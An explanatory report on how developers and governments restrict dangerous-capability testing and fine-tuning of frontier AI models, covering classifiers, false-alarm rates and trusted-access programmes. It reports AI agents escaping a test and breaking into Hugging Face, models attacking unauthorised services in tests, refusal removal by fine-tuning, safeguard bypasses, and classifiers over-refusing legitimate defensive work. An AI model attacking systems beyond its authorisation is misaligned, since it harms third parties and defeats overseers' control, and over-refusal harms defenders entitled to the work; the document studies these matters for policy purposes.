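# Restricting who may test or fine-tune frontier AI models: rules by function, rules by role, and their enforcement

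## What is restricted, and the difference between function rules and role rules

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. Companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI build these models by training very large neural networks on text and other data. Training produces the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Most frontier models are hosted, which means the weights stay on the servers of the developer or a cloud company and customers send requests over the internet. Some developers instead release open-weight models, whose published weights anyone can download, run and alter.

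Developers and governments restrict two activities involving frontier AI models. The first is dangerous-capability evaluation, which means testing whether a model can carry out or help with seriously harmful tasks such as cyberattacks or weapons development. The second is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new data to change its behaviour or skills. Both are routine in the AI industry, but both can also help an attacker. A test of whether a model can write an intrusion tool may produce a working one, and fine-tuning can undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests.

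### How an evaluation works

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body whose members include the large Western developers, describes the usual procedure. Evaluators start with a threat model, which is an account of who might do harm with the model's help, what steps they would take, and which of those steps now hold them back. For biological weapons, the obstacle might be laboratory skill. The evaluators then choose tests relevant to that obstacle. The test that takes the fewest resources compares the new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model already judged safe. A more direct test measures whether the model removes a single obstacle, often by comparing its scores with those of human experts. The test that takes the most resources simulates a large part of the attack. Novices attempt a sequence of harmless stand-in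 tasks, some with the model and some without, and the evaluators measure how much the model raises their success rate.

In cybersecurity, the tests look much like hacking. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) lists capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model with real hacking tools tries to break into a machine inside an isolated environment, and cyber ranges, which simulate a whole network. Both have known weaknesses, because the model receives an explicit target that a real intruder would have to find, and the ranges usually contain no defenders.

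A low score on any of these tests may mean that the model lacks the skill, that it refused to try, or that the evaluators prompted it badly. So evaluators first try to draw out the most the model can do, which is called elicitation. They use better prompts, more tools, more computing time per answer, or a copy of the model that refuses less. They then compare the result with a threshold that the developer fixed in advance, and the developer decides whether the model needs further tests or more safeguards (the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop it from helping with harmful tasks).

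### How fine-tuning works, and what access each activity needs

Fine-tuning adjusts an existing model using a collection of examples or tasks. In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs a request with a good answer, and the training software changes the model's weights slightly to make that answer more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the software changes the weights to make high-scoring responses more probable. A hospital might fine-tune a model on clinical notes, and a software firm might use its own code. Fine-tuning is a shared technique, meaning that the procedure is the same whether its purpose is permitted or forbidden.

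How much of this outsiders can do depends on their access to the model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access by depth, from "black-box" queries to "white-box" control of the model's internals. The table below adapts that scheme.

| Access | Use in evaluation | Use in fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries | Benchmarks and expert probing, though refusals and filters can hide what the model is able to do | None |
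| Reduced-safeguard model (refuses less; filters may be off) | A closer estimate of the model's upper limit | None |
| Training interface on the developer's servers | Tests of what a misuser could train the model to do | Training on the user's own data |
| The weights, or full control of the internals | The most thorough tests, including direct inspection and alteration of the model's internal states | Training towards any objective |

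Full control of a model's internals does not always require a copy of the weights, since a developer can offer much of it through a remote interface or on its own premises. According to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators can often only query the model. Developers have reason to be cautious, because a dishonest evaluator could use a reduced-safeguard model to plan a cyberattack, and even an honest one could leak the data and methods that defeated the safeguards. The danger is greater with more capable models. In 2026 Anthropic judged that its Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced actors with chemical or biological threats.

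### Where evaluation and fine-tuning overlap

Fine-tuning is also one of the better ways to evaluate a model. Safety training can mask abilities that even a poorly funded attacker could recover with a jailbreak (a prompt built to get around the safeguards) or basic fine-tuning. For this reason, the Frontier Model Forum considers it good practice to keep "low-refusal models" for assessment only, and possibly to train them further in the capabilities that cause concern.

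European rules are similar. Developers of general-purpose AI models can sign the European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For risk assessment, the Code defines a "model" to include its most advanced versions with few or no safeguards. It defines elicitation as work to enhance a model's capabilities so that evaluators can measure their full range. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the Code's appendix requires elicitation to match what likely misusers could achieve and includes fine-tuning among the example methods.

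OpenAI provided an example before it released the weights of its gpt-oss models. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the larger model as a capable attacker would. They assumed the attacker had technical expertise and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but could not build such a model from scratch. They first used reinforcement learning to reward compliance with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model could keep its general abilities. They then trained it to be more skilled in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they gave it a web browser and a mixture of specialist datasets, including laboratory protocols into which another model had inserted errors for it to find. For cybersecurity, they trained it on capture-the-flag problems. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release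 the original model, and the company kept the altered versions private.

Finding mistakes in protocols is also a routine part of a laboratory supervisor's job. Wallace and colleagues point out that fine-tuning a model for ordinary science or security work may give it dangerous skills as a by-product, even when no one intends harm. A flat ban on training models not to refuse requests would have forbidden their safety test, but an exemption for anything its operator calls an evaluation would let an attacker produce the same model.

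### Three kinds of rule and one request

A function rule permits or forbids an activity, whoever carries it out. A role rule permits only people or organizations with a given status, such as verified defenders, citizens or accredited auditors, to carry out an activity. A procedural condition governs how people carry out an activity, such as in isolation, under monitoring or with logs, and applies to everyone who does it.

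The request "find vulnerabilities in my code" shows how function rules and role rules differ. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives it as an example of a request whose wording is the same whether it leads to a patch or to a break-in.

A function rule has to name the activity it covers, so whether it forbids or permits searching for vulnerabilities, it treats a programmer repairing her own software the same as an intruder. A narrower rule might allow the search but forbid writing an exploit, the code that uses a flaw to get in. The attacker would still get a list of flaws, while the defender would lose a common way of proving that a flaw is real. A user's claim to own the code does not help much, because the model receives no proof of ownership, and with open-source software the maintainer and the attacker hold identical copies. Function rules work better when a request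 is clearly malicious. OpenAI trains its models to refuse such requests, including requests to steal credentials, and runs classifiers, programs that sort requests or outputs into categories, to detect signs of suspicious activity. It concedes that these measures may also affect developers and security professionals doing legitimate work.

Under a role rule, a model answers a verified security professional but refuses a stranger or gives them a weaker answer. Trusted-access programmes, which give vetted users capabilities withheld from others, follow this pattern. The decision no longer depends on how a request is worded, but the rule disadvantages people without verified status, such as a volunteer who maintains a widely used program and may have no employer to vouch for her. Verified users can also misuse the answers they get, so OpenAI places function rules inside its role rule by forbidding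 even trusted users to exfiltrate data, create or deploy malware, or carry out destructive or unauthorised testing. The ban on unauthorised testing also depends on whether the system's owner agreed, which can't be determined from the request or the user's credentials.

A procedural condition could let anybody make the request, provided that the model works on the code in an isolated environment without internet access and that the developer logs every command. Isolation keeps the model from attacking a live system during the search, but it doesn't stop a person from using the result elsewhere. Logs help with that only if somebody reviews them and can act on what they find.

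### Activities and entities: the argument in finance and in AI policy

Financial regulators have argued over a similar choice for years. *Entity-based vs activity-based regulation* (Borio, Claessens and Tarashev, 2022), a paper by three economists at the Bank for International Settlements, classifies a measure by what the regulator refers to in setting it. A cap on mortgages relative to the value of the house is activity-based because it refers to lending alone. A minimum capital requirement is entity-based because it relates a bank's capital to its risk-weighted assets, and so constrains a combination of activities within one firm.

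Borio and colleagues argue that activity-based rules work better when the activity itself causes the problem and the regulator can constrain it without reference to the rest of the firm. Entity-based rules work better when the danger comes from a combination of activities, as when a bank funds long loans with deposits that customers may withdraw at any time. The main weakness of activity-based rules is therefore that a regulator who considers each activity alone can miss the risks they create together. When rules cover only one type of entity, business can move to firms outside that category. Mortgage caps, for example, may in practice cover only banks. Borio and colleagues recommend using both approaches.

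The parallel with AI is close for function rules and looser for role rules. A capital requirement imposes extra duties on a bank because of everything the bank does, whereas a role rule gives someone a permission that others lack. In both cases, how the rule applies depends partly on the actor's identity or character.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) apply the entity approach to AI developers. They first argue against rules that apply to a model once its training has used a given amount of computing power. Newer models gain much of their ability from computing power used while answering, so a small model can outperform a larger one and still fall below the threshold. Fine-tuning adds another difficulty, because lawmakers must say how much alteration turns an old model into a new one. A rule triggered directly by dangerous properties would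 be worse in one respect, because it would give developers a reason not to look for those properties. They consider rules on uses little better. A 2025 Texas bill on AI in consequential decisions defined "decision" so broadly that it could arguably have covered an employer who used a language model to draft a job description.

Their alternative is to regulate the company, for example if it spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. This would cover risks that no test of a single model reveals. A developer might have one model that is a powerful autonomous agent but has no knowledge of dangerous biology, and a weaker model that has that knowledge. The two together could be more dangerous than either alone.

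Ball and Ramakrishnan consider two objections. The first is that a company might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay under the trigger. They answer that courts and regulators already have ways to treat connected firms as one, and that such manoeuvres would be obvious with so few frontier developers. They are more worried by the second objection, that dangerous capabilities may spread to models well behind the frontier, built or modified by firms the rule does not cover, and they admit they have no very good answer to it. This gap is serious for fine-tuning, because the attacker OpenAI's researchers imagined, with a seven-figure computing budget, would spend less than a hundredth of the sum that triggers the proposed rule. The entity approach suits duties on large developers, such as testing their models and disclosing the results, but it offers little control over people who retrain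 weights that are already public.

### Where a rule can be enforced

The developer of a hosted model has the most direct control over its use, because every request and fine-tuning job passes through the developer's servers. The developer can block requests, check who holds an account and close it. None of that works on a downloaded copy. In that case, the company that rents out computing power may be the next best place to intervene, because fine-tuning a large model takes many chips. These companies know who their customers are and how much computing power they buy, but often not what the customers are training the model to do.

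Contracts can cover some things that technical controls cannot, such as what an outside evaluator does with the results after a test. Charnock and colleagues mention non-disclosure agreements and agreed rules of engagement. But a contract binds only those who accepted it, and a determined violator may be hard to identify or sue. Courts can enforce both contracts and statutes against anyone within their jurisdiction, but they usually act after the breach.

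Export control lets a government require a licence before a technology passes to foreign countries or foreign nationals. US law also covers deemed exports, the release of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States. These rules fit hosted AI poorly because, as Reddie (2026) observes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, a hosted model's weights can stay in the country while access to its capabilities crosses the border. Controlling use then requires the provider to monitor its customers and judge their intentions, so part of the enforcement falls to the company, which acts as gatekeeper.

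Professional licensing regulates the person. A licensing body admits members and can suspend or expel them, and in health care the law reserves certain acts for licensed professions. A licence holder who breaks the rules risks losing their livelihood, while a user who opened an account under a false name may lose only the account.

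## Blocking by type of request

To enforce a function rule on a hosted model, a developer first needs a written policy that sorts requests by type. Anthropic has published a four-category policy for the cybersecurity classifiers on Claude Fable 5, which it released to the general public in June 2026.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, malware development, tampering with logs | Block |
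| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block, until Anthropic can better limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that existing tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
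| Benign use | Debugging, patching, log analysis, incident response, taking malware apart to study it | Allow |

The second category is the most difficult. Anthropic accepts that security professionals do these things every day, and that whether the work is legitimate or harmful depends on who is doing it and with what authorisation. The text of a request proves neither the person's identity nor their authorisation. The boundary with the third category also moves over time, because in six months several other models may be able to find a flaw that only Fable 5 can find today.

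### From the policy to a blocked request

The developer then trains the model to refuse what the policy forbids. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes this training for the model, which the company released in September 2026. Part of the training used simulated agent tasks, so that the model would learn to avoid harmful actions as well as harmful answers.

Classifiers provide a second check. On Astra, a fast classifier first determines whether a conversation relates to biology or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower model trained on the safety policy identifies the type of threat, if any, in the response and blocks high-risk responses. For some higher-risk uses, OpenAI also monitors the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while producing an answer. When the monitor detects signs that a harmful answer is coming, the system pauses the text while a separate check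 determines whether to continue or block it.

A classifier can also trigger a milder response than a refusal. When one fires on Fable 5, a less capable model from Anthropic's Opus series usually answers instead, and the user sees a notice. If the user has switched this feature off, the conversation pauses, and they can edit it and retry. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that material the user never typed can cause a block, because the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that the company's own checks may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long-running tasks with no obvious connection to security.

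Developers also keep records, because some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. When an account passes a risk threshold, OpenAI may escalate it to deeper automated review and sometimes to a human reviewer. The company can then monitor the account more closely, suspend it, or apply a stricter version of the policy to it.

### Why most alarms can be false

Most people who ask a model about security are not attackers, so a classifier with low error rates can still be wrong about most of the requests it flags.

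Suppose a developer receives 1,000,000 security requests, of which 1 in 1,000 is malicious, and its classifier catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. The classifier catches 950 malicious requests, misses 50, and wrongly flags 19,980 of the 999,000 harmless requests. Of the 20,930 requests it flags, 950, or about 4.5%, are malicious.

If *p* is the malicious share of requests, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of flagged requests that are malicious is *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*). The table below applies this formula to 1,000,000 requests, again with illustrative numbers.

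| Malicious share | Malicious requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | True alarms | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 2% | 950 | 19,980 | 4.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 2% | 990 | 19,980 | 4.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 0.2% | 950 | 1,998 | 32% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 2% | 95 | 19,998 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 95% | 2% | 9,500 | 19,800 | 32% |
| 1 in 10 | 95% | 2% | 95,000 | 18,000 | 84% |

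Catching more of the attackers hardly changes the result, but cutting the false-alarm rate to a tenth or applying the classifier to a group with a higher share of attackers changes it a great deal. A developer might therefore apply stricter rules to accounts it already suspects, where the malicious share could be closer to 1 in 10 than 1 in 1,000.

A second check on flagged requests also helps. If it confirms 95% of the true alarms and only 5% of the false ones, about 900 true alarms and 1,000 false ones remain, so nearly half the flags are correct. But the system misses almost 100 malicious requests, up from 50.

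A classifier can be useful even when few of its flags are correct. In the first row of the table, the developer interrupts about 21 harmless requests for every malicious one it stops. That may be a good trade if the interruption means a slightly weaker answer and the malicious request could have led to an attack on a hospital. It is a much worse trade if the attacker can get the same help elsewhere, or if the interrupted user is dealing with an emergency.

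The 95% figure also overstates the protection against persistent attackers, because it is a detection rate for single requests. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker would have a better than even chance of at least one success after 14 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, and a run of failures may draw attention to the account, but repeated attempts still give an attacker a better chance than the single-request rate suggests.

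### Measured error rates

According to OpenAI, Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacker models had written the prompts specifically to get past the refusal training of GPT models, so OpenAI expected the older models to score low. Astra's improvement probably reflects more than familiarity with the test, because half the prompts came from an attacker model that had played no part in producing the training data. The figures are good evidence of a stronger refusal layer, but they don't measure the whole system's detection rate in ordinary use, because the prompts were adversarial and OpenAI ran the test with its production classifiers switched off.

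In biology tests, Astra refused more harmful requests than Sol, but also more benign ones. On OpenAI's own test, Astra wrongly refused 2.2% of benign biology prompts, up from 1.1% for Sol. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested both models with their safeguards and found a larger change. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for Sol, but it also refused 4.7% of benign requests, compared with 1%. At those rates, if 1,000 out of 1,000,000 real requests were malicious, Astra would stop 167 more malicious requests than Sol and refuse about 37,000 more harmless ones. Test prompts are probably harder to classify than everyday requests, so the number of harmless requests refused may be lower in practice.

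Some refusals of legitimate work are deliberate. Defenders use proof-of-concept exploits to confirm that a flaw is real, but with default safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of test tasks that called for one. With the access OpenAI gives to vetted defenders, it completed 92%.

The best evidence from real defenders concerns older models. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 requests that students made to three 2024 models while defending live systems in a US college competition. All the requests were legitimate, but the models refused 12.2% of them, if vague or evasive answers count as refusals. The rate was 34.3% for malware analysis and 43.8% for system hardening, which means closing off weaknesses before an attack. The models refused requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" 2.72 times as often as other requests.

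The models refused 21.8% of students' requests that mentioned authorisation and 11.6% of those that did not. Students might have felt more need to explain themselves when their tasks were riskier, so Campbell and colleagues reworded the requests to remove the claims of authorisation, and refusals fell to 13.7%. The researchers suggest that the models had learned to associate such claims with attempts at deception. An attacker can make the same claims as a defender, so there is some reason to discount them, but it is hard to justify treating them as a sign of bad intent.

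### Fable 5's safeguards and the complaints about them

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means using one model's outputs to train another. It set them to block many requests that were probably harmless. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls these requests a "safety margin" and says the margin was much larger than in any earlier launch. A wide margin catches more malicious requests near the boundary. It also means that someone who finds a minor way around a classifier may reach only harmless material blocked as a precaution.

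TokenKarma's *Anthropic's Fable Guardrails Are Restricting Security Research* reports that security researchers objected within 48 hours of the launch that the safeguards blocked legitimate defensive work. Anthropic had said in its launch announcement that fewer than 5% of sessions involved a switch to the weaker model. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5* (2026) points out that this figure includes correct blocks, so it is only an upper limit on the share of sessions disrupted by mistakes. It is also an average over all users, most of whom never ask about exploits or viruses. On its help page, Anthropic tells people doing routine security work to expect high fallback rates. In an informal test in June 2026, seconds0 found that the classifier blocked 43 of 120 harmless academic questions, or 36%. The sample was small and Anthropic has since changed the classifiers, but the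 result shows that the rate for some subjects could be far above the average.

In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi defended the trade-off by arguing that Anthropic was never going to offer the public the same model without safeguards, so the realistic alternative to being sent to Opus 5% of the time was using Opus all the time. This is persuasive for most users, but less so for security researchers and biologists, who paid for a stronger model and often got the weaker one where they needed it.

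Anthropic tightened Fable 5's cyber safeguards before later loosening them. In June, a US government order led the company to take the model offline, after researchers at Amazon reported a way around the safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding and debugging requests. The company's own tests had found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. On that evidence, users faced more false alarms for very little extra security, although the change may have helped persuade the government to lift the order.

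Anthropic retrained the biology classifier in August to flag fewer benign requests. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company defends the broad first version on the grounds that a more precise one would have delayed the model's release. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September. According to its *System Card* (2026), anyone may use it to look for vulnerabilities in source code. The card also reports that its safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, though they still trigger more readily than those on the less capable Opus 5. Kelly, writing on the blog of the software vendor Waxell, quotes an Anthropic estimate of about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session in Anthropic's coding tool. Anthropic charges for requests that its biology, distillation and AI-development classifiers block before any output, because those classifiers have the lowest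 false-positive rates, but it does not charge for requests that its cyber classifiers block at that stage.

Customers also objected to the record-keeping. Anthropic required 30 days' retention of all traffic on Fable 5, including from business customers, so that it could detect attacks spread over many requests and identify false alarms. It promised not to train models on the data, but a bank or hospital may still face legal and security problems if a supplier holds its prompts for a month. Anthropic later worked with more than 100 customers on a system that stores the records in cloud infrastructure the customer controls. In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, it promised eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 until that system was ready.

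### The refusal of Hugging Face's responders

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, discovered an intrusion that turned out to be the work of OpenAI models that had escaped from a test. To find out what the intruder had done, it had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, which meant submitting many real attack commands and pieces of malicious code to an AI model. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the team first tried leading hosted models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. PromptArmor's *How OpenAI hacked Hugging Face* identifies the hosted models as Claude Opus and Fable, and indicates that they refused a large part of the work but not all of it.

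The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own servers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model locally also kept the attacker's data, and the credentials mentioned in it, inside the team's company.

Anthropic's policy lists log analysis, incident response and the study of malware as benign uses that Fable 5's classifiers should allow. If Fable blocked this work, the classifier was at fault rather than the written rule. An investigator's log and an attacker's instructions can contain the same commands, and a classifier with a wide safety margin is likely to flag both.

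The incident quickly became part of a political argument. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, said that the guardrails had "impaired defensive security" and that American models should not refuse tasks that Chinese models perform. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini (2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*) that defenders cannot rely on tools that refuse to examine malicious code during an attack. Delangue's business depends on open models, but its official account was more restrained. The company wrote that the episode was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and advised defenders to have a capable model ready to run on their own machines before an incident. Not every organisation has the hardware or staff to do this.

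### Layered defence and exceptions

Developers accept that users can sometimes bypass safeguards. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to bypassing, and relies on several imperfect layers to make misuse slow and expensive. Extra layers help less when they fail on the same requests. Two layers that each miss 10% of malicious requests will together miss 1% if their errors are independent, but still 10% if they miss the same ones. For this reason, OpenAI trains Astra's refusals in biology separately from its classifiers. False alarms also add up across layers when any one layer can block a request. Two layers that each wrongly block 2% of harmless requests would together block almost 4% if their errors were independent.

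Developers mainly address the blocking of legitimate users by making exceptions for people they have vetted. OpenAI describes enforcement against accounts as a "coarse tool" that will catch some valuable defensive work, and gives this as a reason for expanding its trusted-access programmes. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* reports that Hugging Face joined OpenAI's programme after the July incident. Anthropic has also begun to use "account trust signals" to reduce false positives, according to its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, so two users who send Opus 5 the same request may get different results.

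## Vetting users: developers' trusted-access programmes

OpenAI and Anthropic each run a trusted-access programme for security work, in which approved users get fewer refusals than the public. These programmes are rules by role that each company writes, applies and enforces itself.

Approval greatly affects what a user can do. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports a test in which Anthropic ran Claude Opus 5.5 five times on each of 10 multistage hacking challenges, under the safeguards that apply at different levels of user approval. For a user without approval, the safeguards blocked all 50 runs at the first prompt. For a user in the lowest approved tier, they blocked 46 runs at some point, and the other four succeeded. For a user in the next tier, they blocked nothing, and the model completed 34 runs. When these safeguards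 no longer block a user, protection against misuse depends on whether the developer has vetted the user properly and monitors what they do.

### From application to withdrawal

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the company's guide for applicants, sets out the procedure in detail. The programme has had three tiers since October 2026.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
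|---|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that a flaw is real | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Users per organisation | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
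| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, though high demand has slowed reviews | None |

An independent researcher applies on her own behalf and needs a physical government-issued photo ID. Anthropic may ask her to take a live selfie. A company applies once, through an administrator of its account, and also gives its legal name, address and business registration number. Both describe the work they want the model for.

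Applicants for Defense Access prove little beyond their identity. They describe their work, accept the terms and, if they are organisations, attest to basic account security. Red Team Access requires evidence that Anthropic can check with a third party. A penetration-testing firm can show an accreditation or a recent credit in the public catalogue of software flaws. A smaller firm with neither can qualify if it has been registered for at least a year, publishes information about its services, employs at least two certified testers and can supply a recent client reference or redacted report. A LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. In-house teams must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Applicants for Specialized Access must also explain what they cannot do in the tier below, and Anthropic reviews them together with the US government.

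On most business accounts, approval has no effect until an administrator assigns it to particular staff. In the two higher tiers, the administrator may add only members of the team named in the application. If a company using Anthropic's developer console exceeds its limit on users, all its workspaces lose the special access until the company is back within the limit. Every tier forbids some acts, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data.

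Anthropic requires most participants to let it retain their data, and by default its staff must be able to review automated safety flags. Amazon's Bedrock cloud service doesn't yet support that review, so most Bedrock customers cannot join. Organisations already exempt from data retention on Anthropic's strongest models may use the programme for internal work with no retention. For those customers, Anthropic has to rely more on its initial vetting and less on finding misuse in the records.

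Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at any time, in its sole discretion, if it sees activity that violates its policies. A rejected applicant can apply again after seven days, preferably with better evidence. The guide describes no appeal, so a testing firm that loses access halfway through a contract depends on Anthropic's willingness to reconsider.

### OpenAI's programme, February to November 2026

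OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot in February. Individuals could pass an automated identity check to get fewer refusals. Teams that wanted a more permissive model had to express interest in an invitation-only route.

In April the company added more tiers and released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 fine-tuned to refuse fewer security requests. The model could also analyse compiled software without the source code, which helps in studying suspected malware. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) describes plans to expand the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, but the new model went first to a limited group of vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers.

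The same announcement warns that permissive models may come with limits on uses that OpenAI cannot see. One example is zero data retention, where the developer keeps no record of requests. Another is access through a third party's platform, where OpenAI may know little about the user, the environment or the purpose. Vetting doesn't reveal what a customer does later, so a developer that cannot see the use relies on the original check alone.

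OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how responses varied with the user's level of access. OpenAI asked for a working exploit for a published flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites. With default safeguards, GPT-5.5 refused and offered harmless alternatives, such as a scanner to find vulnerable versions. With trusted access, the same model wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to try it on, but still refused to run the exploit against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offered to some defenders of critical infrastructure, carried out the attack on a test service. OpenAI trained this model mainly to be more permissive and did not intend it to be much more skilled than GPT-5.5.

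In August OpenAI reorganised the programme, now called Daybreak, into two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved users the general-purpose models without the system-level filters that screen security requests. Daybreak Red gives them models trained for security work, starting with GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the models under each arrangement completed requests for advanced attack techniques, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together.

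| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the filters made almost no difference to these requests, because Sol's own training still led it to refuse them. The comparison is less informative about routine defensive work, which OpenAI designed Blue to support. To let approved users do the advanced work, OpenAI trained a separate model that is far less likely to refuse. Restricting this work by role then depends on preventing everyone else from using that model.

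GPT-6 Cyber followed in November. OpenAI rates its cyber capability as Critical, the highest level in the company's risk framework and one level above its rating for GPT-5.6-Cyber. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) reports that the company gave the model first to selected Daybreak Red customers and planned to extend it to the whole tier over the following weeks. By default, requests sent through OpenAI's API must come from networks OpenAI has approved. A thief who steals a customer's API credentials would therefore also need a way into the customer's network, unless the customer had changed the default.

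### Checking what an approved user's model does

Vetting a user doesn't guarantee that the model will stay within the user's instructions, as OpenAI learned when its own agents broke into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber to attack only the targets a researcher has authorised, and built a test based on the July incident. In the test, the model gets a difficult assignment in an environment whose supporting services are easy to break into, and attacking any of them counts as a violation.

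Riley reports that without special safety instructions from OpenAI, GPT-6 Cyber attacked a forbidden service in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. With the instructions, OpenAI observed no attacks. Some of the improvement may come from practice on a similar problem. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, citing the trade publication CyberScoop, reports that GPT-6 Cyber's training included a simulation of the July break-in. The figures come from OpenAI's own tests, so they don't show how often the model attacks forbidden services in customers' work or how often OpenAI notices.

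OpenAI also monitors how customers use the model. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) lists monitoring for actions outside the user's authorisation, and International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* describes checks on whether the model's behaviour matches that authorisation. These checks help to enforce the ban on unauthorised testing, a function rule that applies to users already admitted under OpenAI's role rule. A penetration tester approved to use GPT-6 Cyber may attack her client's server but not the server next to it, even though the commands might be identical.

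To apply such a rule, the monitor needs a record of which systems are in scope. OpenAI advises Daybreak customers to specify the authorised systems and actions, and to enforce those limits with permission settings. This works well against a model that strays outside them or a tester who types the wrong address, but less well against a dishonest customer, who can list a victim's server as her own. A developer could ask her to prove control of the server by placing a code on it, but an intruder who has already broken in could do that too.

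Anthropic also applies some function rules to approved users. Its safeguards still block Red Team customers in real time if they try to deploy ransomware or test high-risk safety systems. These rules are easier to enforce than a rule about authorisation, because the developer can often recognise the forbidden act without knowing who owns the target.

### Selection by invitation and selection by published criteria

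In April 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI selected users in different ways. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that Claude Mythos Preview, then its strongest model, would go to partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic did not plan to release the model to the public. The partners' software runs on a very large share of the world's computers, so a small number of users could fix flaws that affected many people.

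A week later, OpenAI said it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* quotes Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at the company, as saying, "No one should be in the business of picking winners and losers". OpenAI promised to use clear, objective criteria, such as identity verification, and to automate the process over time.

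Published criteria help applicants the developer does not know, who can see what they must prove and can object if the developer treats them differently from similar applicants. Impostors can also use the criteria to learn which documents to obtain. Invitations are harder to get by fraud because the developer chooses whom to approach, but they favour organisations the developer already knows.

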